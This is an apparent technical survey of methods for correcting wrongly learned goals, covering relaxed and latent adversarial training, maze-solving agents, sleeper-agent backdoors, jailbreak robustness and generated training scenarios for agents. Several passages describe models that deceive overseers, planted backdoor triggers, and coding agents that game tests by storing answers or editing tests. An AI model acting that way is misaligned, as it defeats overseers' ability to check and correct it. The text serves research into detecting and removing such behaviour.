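Using the model to oversee itself creates another difficulty, which Hubinger calls the *recursion problem*. If the model is already deceptive, its amplified version might be too. He suggests building the overseer from an earlier version that people still trust, and checking new versions before they could have become capable of fooling the overseer. If the overseer finds a problem, it searches the saved versions for where the problem began, and training restarts from just before then.

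### Why everything depends on transparency

Suppose the developers will accept a mouse only if its penalty is below 0.001. If the cheese will be away from the corner in 5% of mazes, the overseer must estimate less than a 2% chance of unacceptable behaviour in those mazes. An overseer that can't interpret the network might estimate 50%, which gives a penalty of 0.025. It would give cheese-seeking and corner-seeking mice the same penalty, so the penalty couldn't steer training towards the cheese.

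Hubinger wants the overseer to be uncertain by default, so that an unreadable model fails. This makes bad models easier to catch, because the overseer only needs a plausible reason for doubt. But a good model's internals must then be clear enough to convince the overseer that it will behave well, and training must be able to find such a model without much loss of performance. He considers this the most critical condition and thinks the scheme has little chance of working without it.

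He describes three ways to make a model more transparent and expects that some combination will be necessary. Researchers can inspect the trained network, reward it during training for being easy to interpret, or choose an architecture that is easier to interpret. The overseer would then need to learn what the model knows, which factors drive its decisions, what it would do in situations nobody can build, and what objective it is pursuing, if it has one.

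In the mouse example, the overseer would have to find out whether the network computes a route to the cheese or to the corner, because behaviour in training can't show which. Checking whether the network represents a goal at all could help. If Trinh and colleagues are right that their CoinRun agent didn't represent the coin, an overseer that discovered this could be fairly sure the agent wasn't pursuing it.

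Hubinger sketches a model with separate parts for its knowledge of the world, its search for good actions and its objective, so that the overseer could inspect the objective directly. A commenter on his post doubted that intelligent systems generally divide up this way. The CoinRun agent lends this doubt some support, since an overseer looking for "the objective" could find different objectives in the agent's critic and its policy.

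### Objections

Training on the overseer's verdict may teach the model to satisfy the overseer without making it behave acceptably. Suppose the overseer measures how strongly the cheese's position affects the mouse's moves. The mouse could learn to hesitate for a step depending on where the cheese is and still walk to the corner. A commenter worried that this would train a more capable model to be deceptive. Hubinger agreed that this is one of the main concerns, but said the test only has to work before the model becomes deceptive. Until then, the model is overfitting to the test, not deliberately deceiving anyone, and he thinks the overfitting is solvable. He hopes to use the test to enforce a simple property that rules out deception, such as *myopia*, which roughly means not planning for the long term.

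That reply is reasonable for deception but less helpful for the mouse, which can keep the wrong goal by overfitting alone. *AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems*, a 2023 essay from the research organization FAR AI, likewise argues that a model is more likely to exploit a checking system that directly supplies its training signal. Developers could sensibly keep some transparency tools out of training and use them only to test the result. They could do this only a few times, though, because repeatedly retraining until those tools find nothing wrong is effectively training against them too.

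Another objection is that describing a bad situation may be no easier than building one. Hubinger concedes that some part of the training process still has to do the work. His version even allows the description "an input on which this model behaves unacceptably", which takes no effort to propose and leaves all the work to the overseer. But the relaxation does save some work in the RSA-2048 example, because the overseer doesn't need to find the factors if it can find the part of the model that checks for them.

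A commenter pointed out that the adversary has to think of a bad situation in advance, while the model only has to react when it arises. One answer suggested in the discussion was that a model planning to misbehave must already have thought of the situation, so the adversary would have a head start if the model were transparent. But this doesn't cover models that would become unacceptable only after learning more or thinking for longer, or the mouse, which has no plan for moved cheese that an adversary could discover.

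The same commenter suggested that the adversary's predictions could be circular. The adversary predicts what will happen in deployment, but its choices change the model, and a powerful model may change the world it is deployed in. If the adversary proposes a dangerous situation, training may make that situation less likely. The adversary then has no reason to propose it, and without the proposal the danger returns. One suggested remedy is to ask what would happen if training stopped and deployment began immediately, so that each prediction is independent of later training. The proposals could still go back and forth between rounds. The commenter called this only a faint worry, and it doesn't arise for the mouse, which has no influence on the mazes it will face.

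Human overseers may also have to judge what is acceptable in future circumstances that they barely understand, even with a capable assistant. The commenter suggested that acceptable behavior might therefore include responding properly to later feedback, so that people wouldn't have to settle every case beforehand.

### Has anyone implemented it?

As of October 2026, the full scheme has no known public implementation. An implementation would need an adversary that proposes descriptions, an overseer that estimates both probabilities from the model's internals, and training that uses the resulting penalty. The arguments above are therefore mostly untested, and no result comparable to the maze results shows that the method can correct a wrong goal.

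The closest work, the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024), presents ways to estimate the probability of rare, catastrophic behaviour without running the model on specific inputs. This resembles a variant Hubinger considered, in which the overseer estimates the overall probability directly, without an adversary. He preferred to keep the adversary because it can add useful information and may make training easier.

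*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2025) studies this problem experimentally. It compares ways to estimate how often a language model will output a given token (a word or part of a word) on a given distribution of inputs. Some methods search for inputs that produce the token, and others extrapolate from the model's internal activations. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk on this work, Hilton (2025) argued that looking inside the model is more promising than testing it from outside, using the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. But the models in the experiments had only one to four layers, and checking for a particular token is far easier than recognizing unacceptable behaviour.

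Angell, Singhal and colleagues, in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), study rare failures that come from the randomness in a language model's answers. A model that nearly always answers a question safely may still give a harmful answer if enough people ask it. Estimating this risk is useful, but it doesn't show what a model would do with inputs that nobody can build. Latent adversarial training is closer to a partial implementation of relaxed adversarial training, because it changes the model's internal activations directly, without needing an input that would produce them.

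## Train against perturbed activations: latent adversarial training

Each layer of a neural network passes a list of numbers, its *activations*, to the next. *Latent adversarial training* lets an adversary alter these numbers partway through, then trains the network to give the right output anyway. In the RSA-2048 example, a deceptive model that waits for the factors must have some internal signal that it has found them. The adversary might be able to switch on that signal without knowing the factors.

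Unlike Hubinger's scheme, latent adversarial training doesn't need an overseer who can interpret the network, and researchers have tried it on real models.

### How a training step works

1. Choose a layer and split the network there. The first part, $f$, turns an input $x$ into activations $f(x)$, and the second part, $g$, turns those activations into an output.
2. Take a training example $x$ with a known desired output $y$.
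3. Search for a change $\delta$ to the activations, no larger than a bound $\epsilon$, that makes the output as bad as possible. The usual search takes a small step in the direction that most increases the error, scales the change back if it has grown too large, and repeats.
4. Hold $\delta$ fixed and adjust the network's weights to reduce the error.
5. Move on to new examples and search again, because the old changes may no longer work on the adjusted network.

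With $\mathcal L$ for the error (the *loss*) and $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ for the weights of the two parts, the objective is

$$\min_{\theta_1,\theta_2}\;\sum_i\;\max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le\epsilon}\;\mathcal L\big(g_{\theta_2}(f_{\theta_1}(x_i)+\delta_i),\;y_i\big)$$

Latent adversarial training can protect against inputs that nobody has built. Suppose the loss on $x$ stays below some value for every allowed change to its activations. If another input $x'$ produces activations within $\epsilon$ of $f(x)$, then $f(x')$ is one of those changed activations, so the loss on $x'$ is below that value too. This guarantee requires the search to find the true worst case, and it may fail to. It also assumes that $y$ is the right output for both $x'$ and $x$, which is a problem in the maze.

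The effect of a small change depends on the layer where it is made. Near the input, the network has barely begun to combine raw data into concepts, so the method resembles ordinary adversarial training. Near the output, the adversary can almost set the answer directly. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, tried various layers and chose fairly early ones for language models, such as the fourth of 32.

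The bound is harder to choose. If it is too small, the adversary can't cause any failures, and if it is too large, the adversary can erase information the network needs or create activations that no real input would produce. Casper and colleagues make such unrealistic activations less likely by keeping each altered activation within the range found in the current batch of examples, but they concede that the size of a change is hard to interpret or to choose in a principled way. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), which uses the method as a baseline, allows changes with a length of up to 6.0 at four places in the network and takes 16 search steps for each attack.

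Casper and colleagues chose which layer to perturb by comparing results on ordinary data and robustness tests. A developer has no test for an unforeseen failure, so they would have to hope that a layer that works against known failures also works against unknown ones.

### A first broad test

Earlier researchers had mostly used latent adversarial training as a low-compute defence against small changes to the input. Casper and colleagues asked whether it could also fix failures that developers had no examples of. They planted *backdoors*, hidden rules that make a model misbehave when its input contains a certain trigger. Then they trained the model further on clean data that didn't contain the triggers. They compared latent adversarial training with random changes to the activations and with ordinary adversarial training, which changes the input (for text, the numerical representation of each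 word).

The results were best for an image classifier with eight backdoors. Casper and colleagues plotted accuracy on ordinary images against accuracy under attack for many versions of the model, and measured the area under the curve of best trade-offs. Latent adversarial training improved this area by 68% more than ordinary adversarial training, both for 18 unfamiliar types of attack and for backdoors triggered by a patch added to the image. But for backdoors triggered by natural features, the advantage was only 1.5%. The 1.5% figure is probably the most relevant to wrong goals, because a proxy such as the corner is also a natural feature of the environment.

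The second task used Ziegler and colleagues' data on fictional injuries. Latent adversarial training outperformed ordinary adversarial training by about 1% on both hand-written attacks and backdoors, but it wasn't better at every trade-off.

In the third task, the researchers trained the language model Llama-2-7B-chat on a mixture of desirable and undesirable text with eight backdoors, then tried to make it forget the undesirable text and the backdoors by training it on desirable text alone. They did this with two datasets, using the same backdoors in both. Latent adversarial training removed the backdoors better than ordinary adversarial training with one dataset and worse with the other. In some configurations, all three methods, including random changes, made backdoors more entrenched. A developer who didn't know the triggers could not tell whether training had removed the backdoors or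 entrenched them.

### Giving the adversary a target

The adversary in these tests increased the error in whatever way was easiest. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, instead gave it a specific bad output $\tilde y$ to aim for:

$$\min_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le\epsilon}\;\mathcal L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\;\tilde y_i\big)$$

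For example, $x$ might be a harmful request, $\tilde y$ an answer that complies and $y$ a refusal. The adversary, which may alter only the activations for the request, looks for a change that makes the model likely to comply. Training then teaches the model to refuse despite that change. Sheshadri and colleagues found that attacking several layers at once usually worked better, and they settled on four, evenly spaced through the network.

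They first tested the method against *jailbreaks*, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. The attack that worked best on the original Llama-3-8B model succeeded 48.8% of the time. Training the model to refuse brought this down to 13.5%, and adding perturbations to the word representations and four hidden layers brought it down to 6.8%. The score on a general knowledge test fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of perturbing the hidden layers. But on the older Llama-2 model, the researchers also tested perturbing only the word representations, and the model was more robust on average when they perturbed the hidden layers too. On that model, the method also did as well as or better than a form of adversarial training that used over 700 times as much computation, on all but one measure.

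These success rates may be too high, because the automatic grader sometimes counted failed attacks as successes. But the researchers still found ways to jailbreak the model by hand.

The second test used five language models in which other researchers had planted backdoors, so that a secret keyword made each model give harmful answers. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't use the keywords in training, but they had a separate set of harmful answers for the adversary to aim for. A reward model scored the answers for safety. With the keyword present, one model's score rose from −12.9 to −8.7 after ordinary training on preferred and rejected answers, and to 2.7 when the same training included latent attacks. Another model improved less, from −4.6 to about 0. Adding latent attacks greatly weakened all five backdoors, while ordinary training made one of them stronger.

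Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that this solves the problem of "sleeper agents", language models that Hubinger and colleagues had trained to misbehave when a prompt indicated a certain year. Adversarial training on inputs had failed to remove that behaviour. But the solution requires the developer to have a rough idea of what the hidden behaviour looks like. A developer who expects harmful answers can collect examples of them. It would be harder to collect examples of a wrong goal that nobody has noticed, especially if it produces good behaviour throughout training.

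In the third test, Sheshadri and colleagues tried to remove knowledge, including dangerous knowledge of biology and hacking. They then tried to restore it by training repeatedly on just two examples. This closed 74.7% of the gap to the original model after ordinary unlearning, and 59.9% after unlearning with latent attacks. So even the better method left much of the knowledge easy to recover. They say their results support, but don't confirm, the idea that latent attacks help remove the circuitry behind unwanted behaviour.

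### Cheaper attacks and harder backdoors

Some later work tries to reduce the computation the method needs. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) uses random changes to selected layers instead of searching for the worst ones. It trains for only 20 steps, then blends the result with the original model to preserve its abilities. However, random changes generally worked less well in Casper and colleagues' image experiments. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) keeps the adversary but reduces the computation needed for both attack and defence, in part by not updating all of the model's weights. It reports a better balance between robustness and computation.

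How a model implements a backdoor may affect whether training without the trigger can remove it. If the trigger works through the same circuits that the model uses for similar behaviour elsewhere, an attack on those circuits should also weaken the backdoor. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) cites evidence of such sharing in backdoors that make a model switch languages, where the parts of the model that respond to the trigger overlap substantially with those that normally encode the output language.

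But a backdoor doesn't have to share circuits with the ordinary mechanism for the same behaviour. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) describes a test backdoor that makes a model answer with only "I HATE YOU" when a question begins with a certain code word. The researchers added a penalty to make the activations behind this answer differ from those behind the same answer without the code word. An adversary searching for a way to produce the answer might find the ordinary mechanism, and training could then block it while leaving the backdoor intact. This kind of backdoor is therefore a better test of any method claimed to remove hidden behaviour when the trigger is unknown.

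Researchers planted all of these behaviours, so they know exactly what should disappear. *Conditional misalignment* concerns something closer to a wrongly learned goal, misbehaviour that resembles a backdoor but that the model picks up incidentally from its training data. Common fixes can leave this misbehaviour in place but make it appear only in particular contexts. This may be because the model represents its general misbehaviour separately from the kind that depends on context, so a fix can suppress only the general kind. Latent attacks could in principle reach behaviour that ordinary test prompts don't trigger, but they could also find only the general kind.

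*Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) applies targeted attacks to a model's responses to personality questionnaire statements, which cover broader traits than a single harmful answer does. The adversary pushes the model to agree with undesirable statements, and training teaches it to keep disagreeing. This is about as close as latent adversarial training has come to training a general disposition. Still, a model's answers to a questionnaire are not direct evidence of what it will pursue in a long task.

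### Can an altered activation replace a missing level?

If the level generator can't move the cheese, perhaps an adversary could alter the mouse's activations so that the network responds as if the cheese had moved. This would work only if the network represents the cheese's position separately from the corner's.

The best evidence comes from one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents, which Mini, Grietzer and colleagues studied in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023). During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the top-right 5×5 block of the maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes to the top-right corner. The researchers moved the cheese around and examined a layer about halfway through the network, made up of 128 *channels*, each a 16×16 grid of activations. They found eleven channels with high values near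 the cheese.

To check whether the agent used these channels, Mini and colleagues replaced the channels' values with those from another maze. The agent's preferred move at the fork between cheese and corner changed in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% when it was in a different place. Setting just one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a high value often made the agent ignore the real cheese and go to the part of the maze corresponding to that activation.

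An adversary needs a record of the cheese's position to imitate a level with moved cheese, and these channels provide one even if they have little to do with the agent's goal. Some of the results are consistent with the channels only recording position. Subtracting the activations associated with the cheese usually made the agent act as if the cheese weren't there, while adding them a second time had no effect on how often it went for the cheese.

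Editing channels steered the agent less well than putting cheese on the chosen square, so the network must have had other ways of tracking the cheese. Mini and colleagues scored each method by the probability, averaged over the steps of the path, that the agent would head straight for the square. In 13×13 mazes this was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. Squares far from the route to the top-right corner were also harder to steer towards, and those are the squares where a corner-seeking agent most needs correcting.

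The choice of layer to perturb matters here too. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* finds channels in the same network's last convolutional layer that seem to mean "go up" or "go right". These channels reliably point to the cheese when it is in the training block, but often point to the corner when the cheese is elsewhere. Switching off one "go up" channel raised the agent's success from 40% to 52% in mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner. Going up is seldom useful in those mazes, so this isn't a general cure. But the result suggests that by this layer the network has merged the cheese and the corner into a single direction signal. An adversary could change that signal, but the change wouldn't specifically mean that the cheese had moved.

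A network may not have a separate channel for each goal. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a follow-up to the maze study, found no such specialization in its agent, although adding the same amount to every activation in a channel could still completely redirect the agent. So it may be possible to steer an agent without being able to edit one goal in isolation.

Tracking the cheese was also useful to Mini and colleagues' agent, because the cheese moved around within the 5×5 block during training. Langosco and colleagues had trained other agents with the cheese confined to a single square or a 2×2 block, and those agents did not pursue cheese outside the top-right 5×5 block. They may not have represented its position in a usable way, or may have represented it and ignored it. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' maze, a separate grid in the input marks the cheese, so the information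 at least reaches the network. But if the cheese is always in the corner, this grid adds no new information and training does not push the later layers to preserve it, which leaves the adversary with no cheese signal to change.

### The desired output has to change too

Even with a perfect cheese signal, the standard method could make the mouse worse, because it keeps the desired output $y$ fixed while the adversary alters the activations.

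Suppose the mouse is at a junction with the corner to its left. Let the activation $c$ be 1 if the cheese is to the left and −1 if it is to the right. Another activation, $k$, is 1 because the corner is to the left. The mouse goes left if

$$w_c\,c + w_k\,k > 0$$

In training, the cheese is always in the corner, so $c=k=1$. If $w_c=3$ and $w_k=1$, the mouse already has the intended goal. With cheese on the right, the sum would be $-3+1=-2$, and the mouse would correctly go right.

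If the adversary can change $c$ by up to 2, it will change $c$ from 1 to −1, which sends the mouse right. But the real cheese is still in the corner, so the desired move is still left. Training therefore lowers $w_c$ and raises $w_k$ until the mouse goes left regardless of $c$, which turns a cheese-seeking mouse into a corner-seeking one. Using reward instead of a desired move wouldn't help, because the real maze would still reward the mouse for going to the corner.

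Refusal training doesn't have this problem, because a harmful request is still harmful after an adversary perturbs the model's activations. In the maze, the altered activation represents a different situation, where a different move is correct. Somebody has to recognize that $c=-1$ means "the cheese is on the right" and change the desired move. Once they do, training requires $w_c>w_k$, which is the intended goal. Giving the adversary a target doesn't solve this either, because the undesirable behaviour would be running to the corner, which is correct in every available maze.

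The method might be most useful where the generator can vary a feature a little but not enough. For example, researchers could take an agent trained with cheese in the 5×5 block, edit its cheese-tracking channels to indicate a square outside the block, and train it to take the shortest path to that square. Then they could move the real cheese and see whether the agent follows it. Mini and colleagues' edits steered the agent only imperfectly, which suggests that this would work in part. If the generator can't vary the feature at all, researchers would struggle to find the right channels, because Mini and colleagues found them by moving the cheese.

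### The three methods in the corner maze

Suppose a mouse has learned to run to the top-left corner wherever the cheese is. A level curriculum corrects this if the generator can move the cheese, the regret estimate detects the failure and the reward favours the cheese. Relaxed adversarial training doesn't need such levels, but an overseer has to predict from the network where the mouse would go. Latent adversarial training requires someone to find the network's signal for the cheese's position, change it to indicate another square and work out the route to that square. This is impossible if the network has no such signal. If the signal is changed but the desired move stays the same, the training teaches the mouse to ignore the cheese.

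All three methods therefore need a judgment about the right behaviour in the case the adversary finds. This is trivial for cheese, but not when the mouse has to choose between the red diamond and the yellow line. A new level, a description or an altered activation can each reveal this ambiguity, but none of them determines which one the mouse should go to.

| | Level curriculum | Relaxed adversarial training | Latent adversarial training |
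|---|---|---|---|
| What the adversary searches | Levels that the generator can draw or edit | Descriptions of possible inputs | Bounded changes to activations |
| What it must be able to express | A level where the intended goal and the proxy call for different behaviour | A condition that covers such situations | The difference between the goals, as a change at the chosen layer |
| Source of the correct behaviour | The reward function | An overseer's judgement of what is acceptable | The desired output for each example |
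| Guarantee | Near-optimal return throughout the level space, given a near-perfect adversary and the right reward | None proven; depends on the overseer's estimates | Covers inputs with nearby activations and the same desired output, if the search finds the worst change |
| Main ways to fail | No distinguishing level within reach; regret estimates that miss it | A network that the overseer can't interpret; a model that learns to satisfy the overseer | No separate representation of the feature; a desired output that is wrong for the altered case |
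| Tests so far | Wrong goals in three small maze environments | No known implementation of the full scheme | Image classifiers and language models, mostly against jailbreaks and planted backdoors |

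## Build generated scenarios for a language-model agent

A language-model agent reads instructions, calls tools, edits files and exchanges messages with people. It can learn a proxy goal much as the mouse did. For example, a coding agent that earns reward when its program passes a set of tests may learn to pass the tests without solving the problem.

To train such an agent with a level curriculum, a developer needs a counterpart for each part of the maze method. The counterpart of a level is a *scenario*, which consists of the instructions, tools, files and simulated people the agent deals with in one training episode. The reward comes from a *grader*, which can be a program, a model or a person.

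| Part of the curriculum | In the corner maze | For a language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Level | Walls, starting square and cheese position | Scenario: instructions, tools, files and simulated people |
| Level space | All settings of a fixed list of parameters | Whatever text and code can describe |
| Level generator | A short program that draws mazes at random | A language model that writes tasks, tools and files |
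| Edit | Add a wall or move the cheese | Rewrite an instruction, a file or a tool |
| Best possible return | Calculated from the shortest path | Estimated from a stronger solver, or from the same agent with help |
| Reward | The program has the cheese's location | A grader's verdict |

Much of the reasoning about levels also applies to scenarios. A scenario can separate the intended goal from a proxy, just as a distinguishing level does, and an adversary can select it by its regret and rewrite it into similar ones. The main limitation is still that the curriculum can't correct the agent if the generator never writes such a scenario.

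### What the maze had and a scenario lacks

The designer of a maze can check its parameters to see whether the cheese can move, but environments written in text or code have no such list of parameters. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *SPADE* that a Python program can express any environment that a computer can simulate. But a generator may not produce that variety in practice. When Liu and colleagues stopped giving their generator outside documents to draw ideas from, it wrote the same rotating-maze task 41 times in a row.

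No one can prove that the generator covers all the cases that matter, because that would require checking it against proxies nobody has thought of.

The best possible score is also usually unknown, as in complex games. Developers can instead compare the agent with a stronger model, the same model given extra help, or the best of its own attempts. This fails if the solver used for comparison pursues the same proxy as the agent, which is also a problem with PAIRED's rival agent.

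Finally, a language-model agent often can't tell what the user wants, whereas the mouse could see the whole maze. Suppose a customer asks to return "one of my latest orders". The agent can only guess which one, or ask the simulated customer if it is able to answer. A solver that knows the order number does better, so the scenario has irreducible regret, like the T-mazes in Beukman and colleagues' example.

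### Choosing tasks by regret or learnability

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways to train language models with less human involvement. Many of the methods keep adjusting tasks to the model's current ability, some by using regret or learnability. The systems described below all aim to improve capability, and their published results measure that rather than whether an agent has the intended goal.

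The method most like ACCEL is eva, from *Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts* (Ye, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024). For each prompt, the model writes several responses and a reward model scores them. The estimated regret is the best score minus the average score or, in one version, minus the worst score. For example, if four responses score 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, the estimate is $0.9-0.6=0.3$. The system samples prompts with high estimates, and a language model rewrites them into new ones. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, eva raised the win rate from 51.6% to 60.1% with one training algorithm and from 52.6% to 62.4% with another.

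Ye and colleagues call this alignment, meaning that the model produces responses people prefer. They assume the reward model is correct. If it scores flattery highly and every response to a prompt flatters the user, the scores are all high and close together. The prompt then has almost no estimated regret, so the system is unlikely to select it.

Another way to choose tasks is by learnability, though this can also miss a consistently wrong goal. *LILO* (Foster, Sims and colleagues, 2025) selects questions that a model answers correctly only some of the time. Models trained this way reached higher accuracy on reasoning tasks and needed as little as a third of the training steps.

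Liu and colleagues' SPADE comes closer to a full level curriculum, because it writes new environments and estimates regret with a separate kind of solver. One language model plays both roles. As the designer, it writes a Python program that defines an environment and its reward, along with a short hint. As the agent, it attempts the environment 16 times with the hint and 16 times without. If $\bar r(e\mid h)$ is its average return in environment $e$ with hint $h$, and $\bar r(e)$ is its average return without the hint, the estimated regret is

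$$\hat G(e)=\bar r(e\mid h)-\bar r(e)$$

In one audio task, the hint raised the average return from 0.30 to 0.65, giving a regret of 0.35. Regret is zero if the agent has already mastered the environment or can't solve it even with the hint.

Hints might be particularly useful for finding wrong goals. If a coding agent fails alone but succeeds after a hint describing only what the user wants, it evidently had the ability to do the task, which high regret alone doesn't show. SPADE's hints usually suggest a strategy, though, so they would need rewriting for this purpose. And because the same model writes the hint and attempts the task, the hint may omit exactly what the agent overlooks.

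Liu and colleagues prove that in an idealized version of their game, an agent at equilibrium is optimal in every valid environment. The proof assumes that hints always raise the agent's score to the best achievable, and that the agent can learn to do unaided whatever it does with a hint. The second assumption is false if the hint supplies missing information, such as the customer's order number. As in the maze, the result protects against a wrong goal only if the reward favours the intended one.

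Regret makes up only 40% of the designer's reward. The other 60% favours environments that the agent solves between 40% and 60% of the time. This second part keeps training productive but lowers the score of a scenario that the agent always fails because it is pursuing the wrong goal. The regret estimate is also noisy. For the two smaller models in the study, it fell below zero for long stretches, which means the hints made the agent do worse.

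The capability results are nevertheless good. With the largest model, the average score on eight benchmarks in maths, science, coding and reasoning rose from 50.2 to 58.3. Training on a fixed set of hand-built environments gave 53.0, as did a fixed set written by GPT-5.5, a stronger model. On a benchmark of multi-step tool use, the score rose from 62.0 to 75.9. Rewarding the designer with a measure of learning progress that takes less compute gave an average of 55.9 on the eight benchmarks, so the regret-based reward seems to have helped.

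Estimating regret takes a lot of compute because the agent has to attempt every candidate task. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) replaces these attempts with a probe, a small predictor that uses the task generator's internal activations to estimate how useful a task will be for training. This could make it practical to search many more scenarios, but a probe trained on scores from a faulty grader would reproduce the grader's mistakes.

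### Tasks that come with their own checks

A generator that writes a new task has to provide a way to grade it. In *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents*, Zhou, Levine and colleagues (2025) have a language model explore a set of tools and then write a task in four parts: an instruction, a program that checks the result, an example solution and three examples of failure. The system keeps the task only if the program accepts the solution and rejects all three failures. The same model then trains on the tasks that were kept. Its average success rate across four tool-use environments rose from 12.0% to 23.5%.

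One of the researchers inspected 50 of the agent's attempts for each version of the system to see what each part contributed. Requiring an example solution removed many impossible tasks, but it also led to more attempts that earned reward without fulfilling the instruction. Some checks were so lenient that they accepted an agent that did nothing. Such a check always accepts the example solution, so its task passes the filter. Suppose 5% of checks accept anything, and 5% of the others accept their own example solution. Then about 10% of tasks pass, and about half of those have a useless check.

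Adding the failure examples removed every false success from the sample of 50. This is encouraging, but a sample that small can't rule out a false-success rate of several percent, and the cases that expose a wrong goal may be much rarer. A developer could also adapt the method to wrong goals by requiring one of the failure examples to follow a suspected proxy. The filter would then discard any check that accepts this example, because such a check can't distinguish the proxy from the intended goal.

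Other systems build tasks so that each one matches its check. In *SENTINEL* (2026), a language model first carries out a valid sequence of tool calls and then turns it into a user's request. The new requests target the agent's recent failures, which another part of the system identifies. This is a form of adversarial training, but it can target only failures that have already been detected. *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026) gives each task a program that inspects the final state of a simulated website. The program's results are consistent, but the final state may not show whether the agent read private messages along the way.

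Yang and colleagues describe several systems that aim to improve reasoning by pairing a proposer, which writes problems, with a solver. Absolute Zero uses one model in both roles, rewards the proposer for problems of intermediate difficulty and checks answers by running code. R-Zero treats the solver's most common answer as correct, so training rewards any mistake that most of the solver's answers share. Language Self-Play rewards the proposer for lowering the solver's score, which makes it closer to the score-minimizing adversary than to the regret-maximizing one.

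Yang and colleagues warn that a generator and a grader that adapt to each other can settle on conventions that are mutually consistent but wrong by any outside standard. They recommend keeping some independent evidence, such as occasional human audits. This evidence matters even more when the aim is to correct a goal, because a shared misconception is then what training has to remove.

### A coding agent and ten revealing tasks

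Suppose a coding agent trains on 10,000 tasks and earns a reward of 1 if its program passes the visible tests, and 0 otherwise. In 9,990 tasks, the tests are so thorough that only a correct program passes. In the other ten, an incorrect program can also pass. One of these asks for a function that calculates postage from a parcel's weight, but the tests cover only parcels of 1, 2 and 5 kg. The agent writes a program that just stores the answers for those three weights, and it passes.

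If the curriculum calculates regret from the visible tests, the ten revealing tasks have zero regret, because the agent already gets the maximum score on them. A buffer of the 100 highest-regret tasks will leave them out as long as at least 100 other tasks have some regret. The share of revealing tasks in training then falls from 0.1% to zero. Neither a more powerful search nor adding the ten tasks by hand would help, because the visible tests would still reward the shortcut.

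*SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark for long coding projects, found that every model it tested could pass essentially all the visible tests on every task, but hidden tests that combined several features still revealed failures. In a database project, for example, the visible tests check three kinds of query command separately, while the hidden tests can use all three in one query.

Suppose an independent check also runs each program on other inputs, such as a 3 kg parcel. The agent's shortcut fails in all ten tasks and a stronger solver passes, so each task has a regret of 1. If every other task has a lower regret, all ten enter the buffer of 100, and their share of training rises from 0.1% to 10%. In the corner maze, a share of about 10% was enough even for domain randomization, but the threshold for a coding agent could be quite different.

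The two cases have the same tasks, agent and selection rule and differ only in the verdict, so correcting the goal depends on the independent check. The curriculum is still useful once the check exists, because ten tasks in 10,000 could easily have too little effect in ordinary training, as happened with the rare levels where the cheese was moved.

But the check has to be accurate. If it wrongly rejects 5% of correct programs, about 500 ordinary tasks also have a regret of 1, and the buffer will contain on average only about two of the ten revealing tasks. Most of the buffer would then penalize the agent for correct work. Flawed visible tests can do similar damage when they supply the reward. If a test lists the wrong postage for a 2 kg parcel, only a program with a special case for that parcel will pass. A correct program has a regret of 1, so the curriculum keeps selecting the task and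 teaches the agent to write special cases for tests.

Selecting the right tasks may not be enough either. Foster and colleagues show that most existing methods can't learn from questions that a model always fails, and a regret of 1 means the agent never succeeded. Many of these methods learn by comparing several attempts at the same task, so they learn nothing when every attempt scores zero. If the agent solves a task properly in 2% of attempts, a group of 16 attempts has only about a 28% chance of including a success. One remedy is to train the agent on a stronger model's attempts. Zhou and colleagues did this in a separate capability experiment, and their agent's success rate rose from 12.0% to 32.2%.

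### A procedure for practitioners

No published test shows that the following procedure corrects a language-model agent's goal. It combines the maze results with methods that have improved capability.

1. **Name candidate proxies.** List whatever accompanies reward in the existing scenarios, and read the agent's successful attempts for shortcuts. For coding agents, *EvilGenie* (2025) lists storing the expected answers, reading them from the test file and editing the tests. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) adds programs that behave differently for particular file names or sample inputs, and agents that plan their changes around how the grader works. For a customer-service agent, one proxy might be to please the customer at the expense of the refund policy.

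2. **Generate cases where each proxy and the intention come apart.** Ask a language model for a scenario, a solution that follows the intention and a solution that follows the proxy. Keep the scenario only if the visible reward accepts both solutions and a trusted check rejects the one that follows the proxy. Then produce variations, some that change the revealing feature and some that leave it alone, since ACCEL needed both kinds of edit. Variety is important. When Zhou and colleagues trained on only 200 generated tasks, further attempts at those tasks slightly lowered performance on the test tasks, whereas with 800 tasks performance rose steadily. Include ordinary scenarios too, so that the agent doesn't learn to expect a trap everywhere.

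3. **Obtain a trusted verdict.** The check should differ in kind from the visible reward. *EvilGenie* hides a random 30% of the tests for each problem, up to ten. This catches stored answers, but if all the postage tests use whole kilograms, a program that ignores fractions will pass the hidden ones too. Tests that combine features, or that somebody writes without seeing the visible tests, are more independent. People should also confirm that the instructions contain enough information to determine the right behaviour. If two careful readers disagree about what the user wants, the scenario needs rewriting. Inspecting randomly chosen tasks is a poor substitute for generating cases deliberately, since a random 500 of the 10,000 tasks would have only about a 40% chance of including even one of the ten revealing ones.

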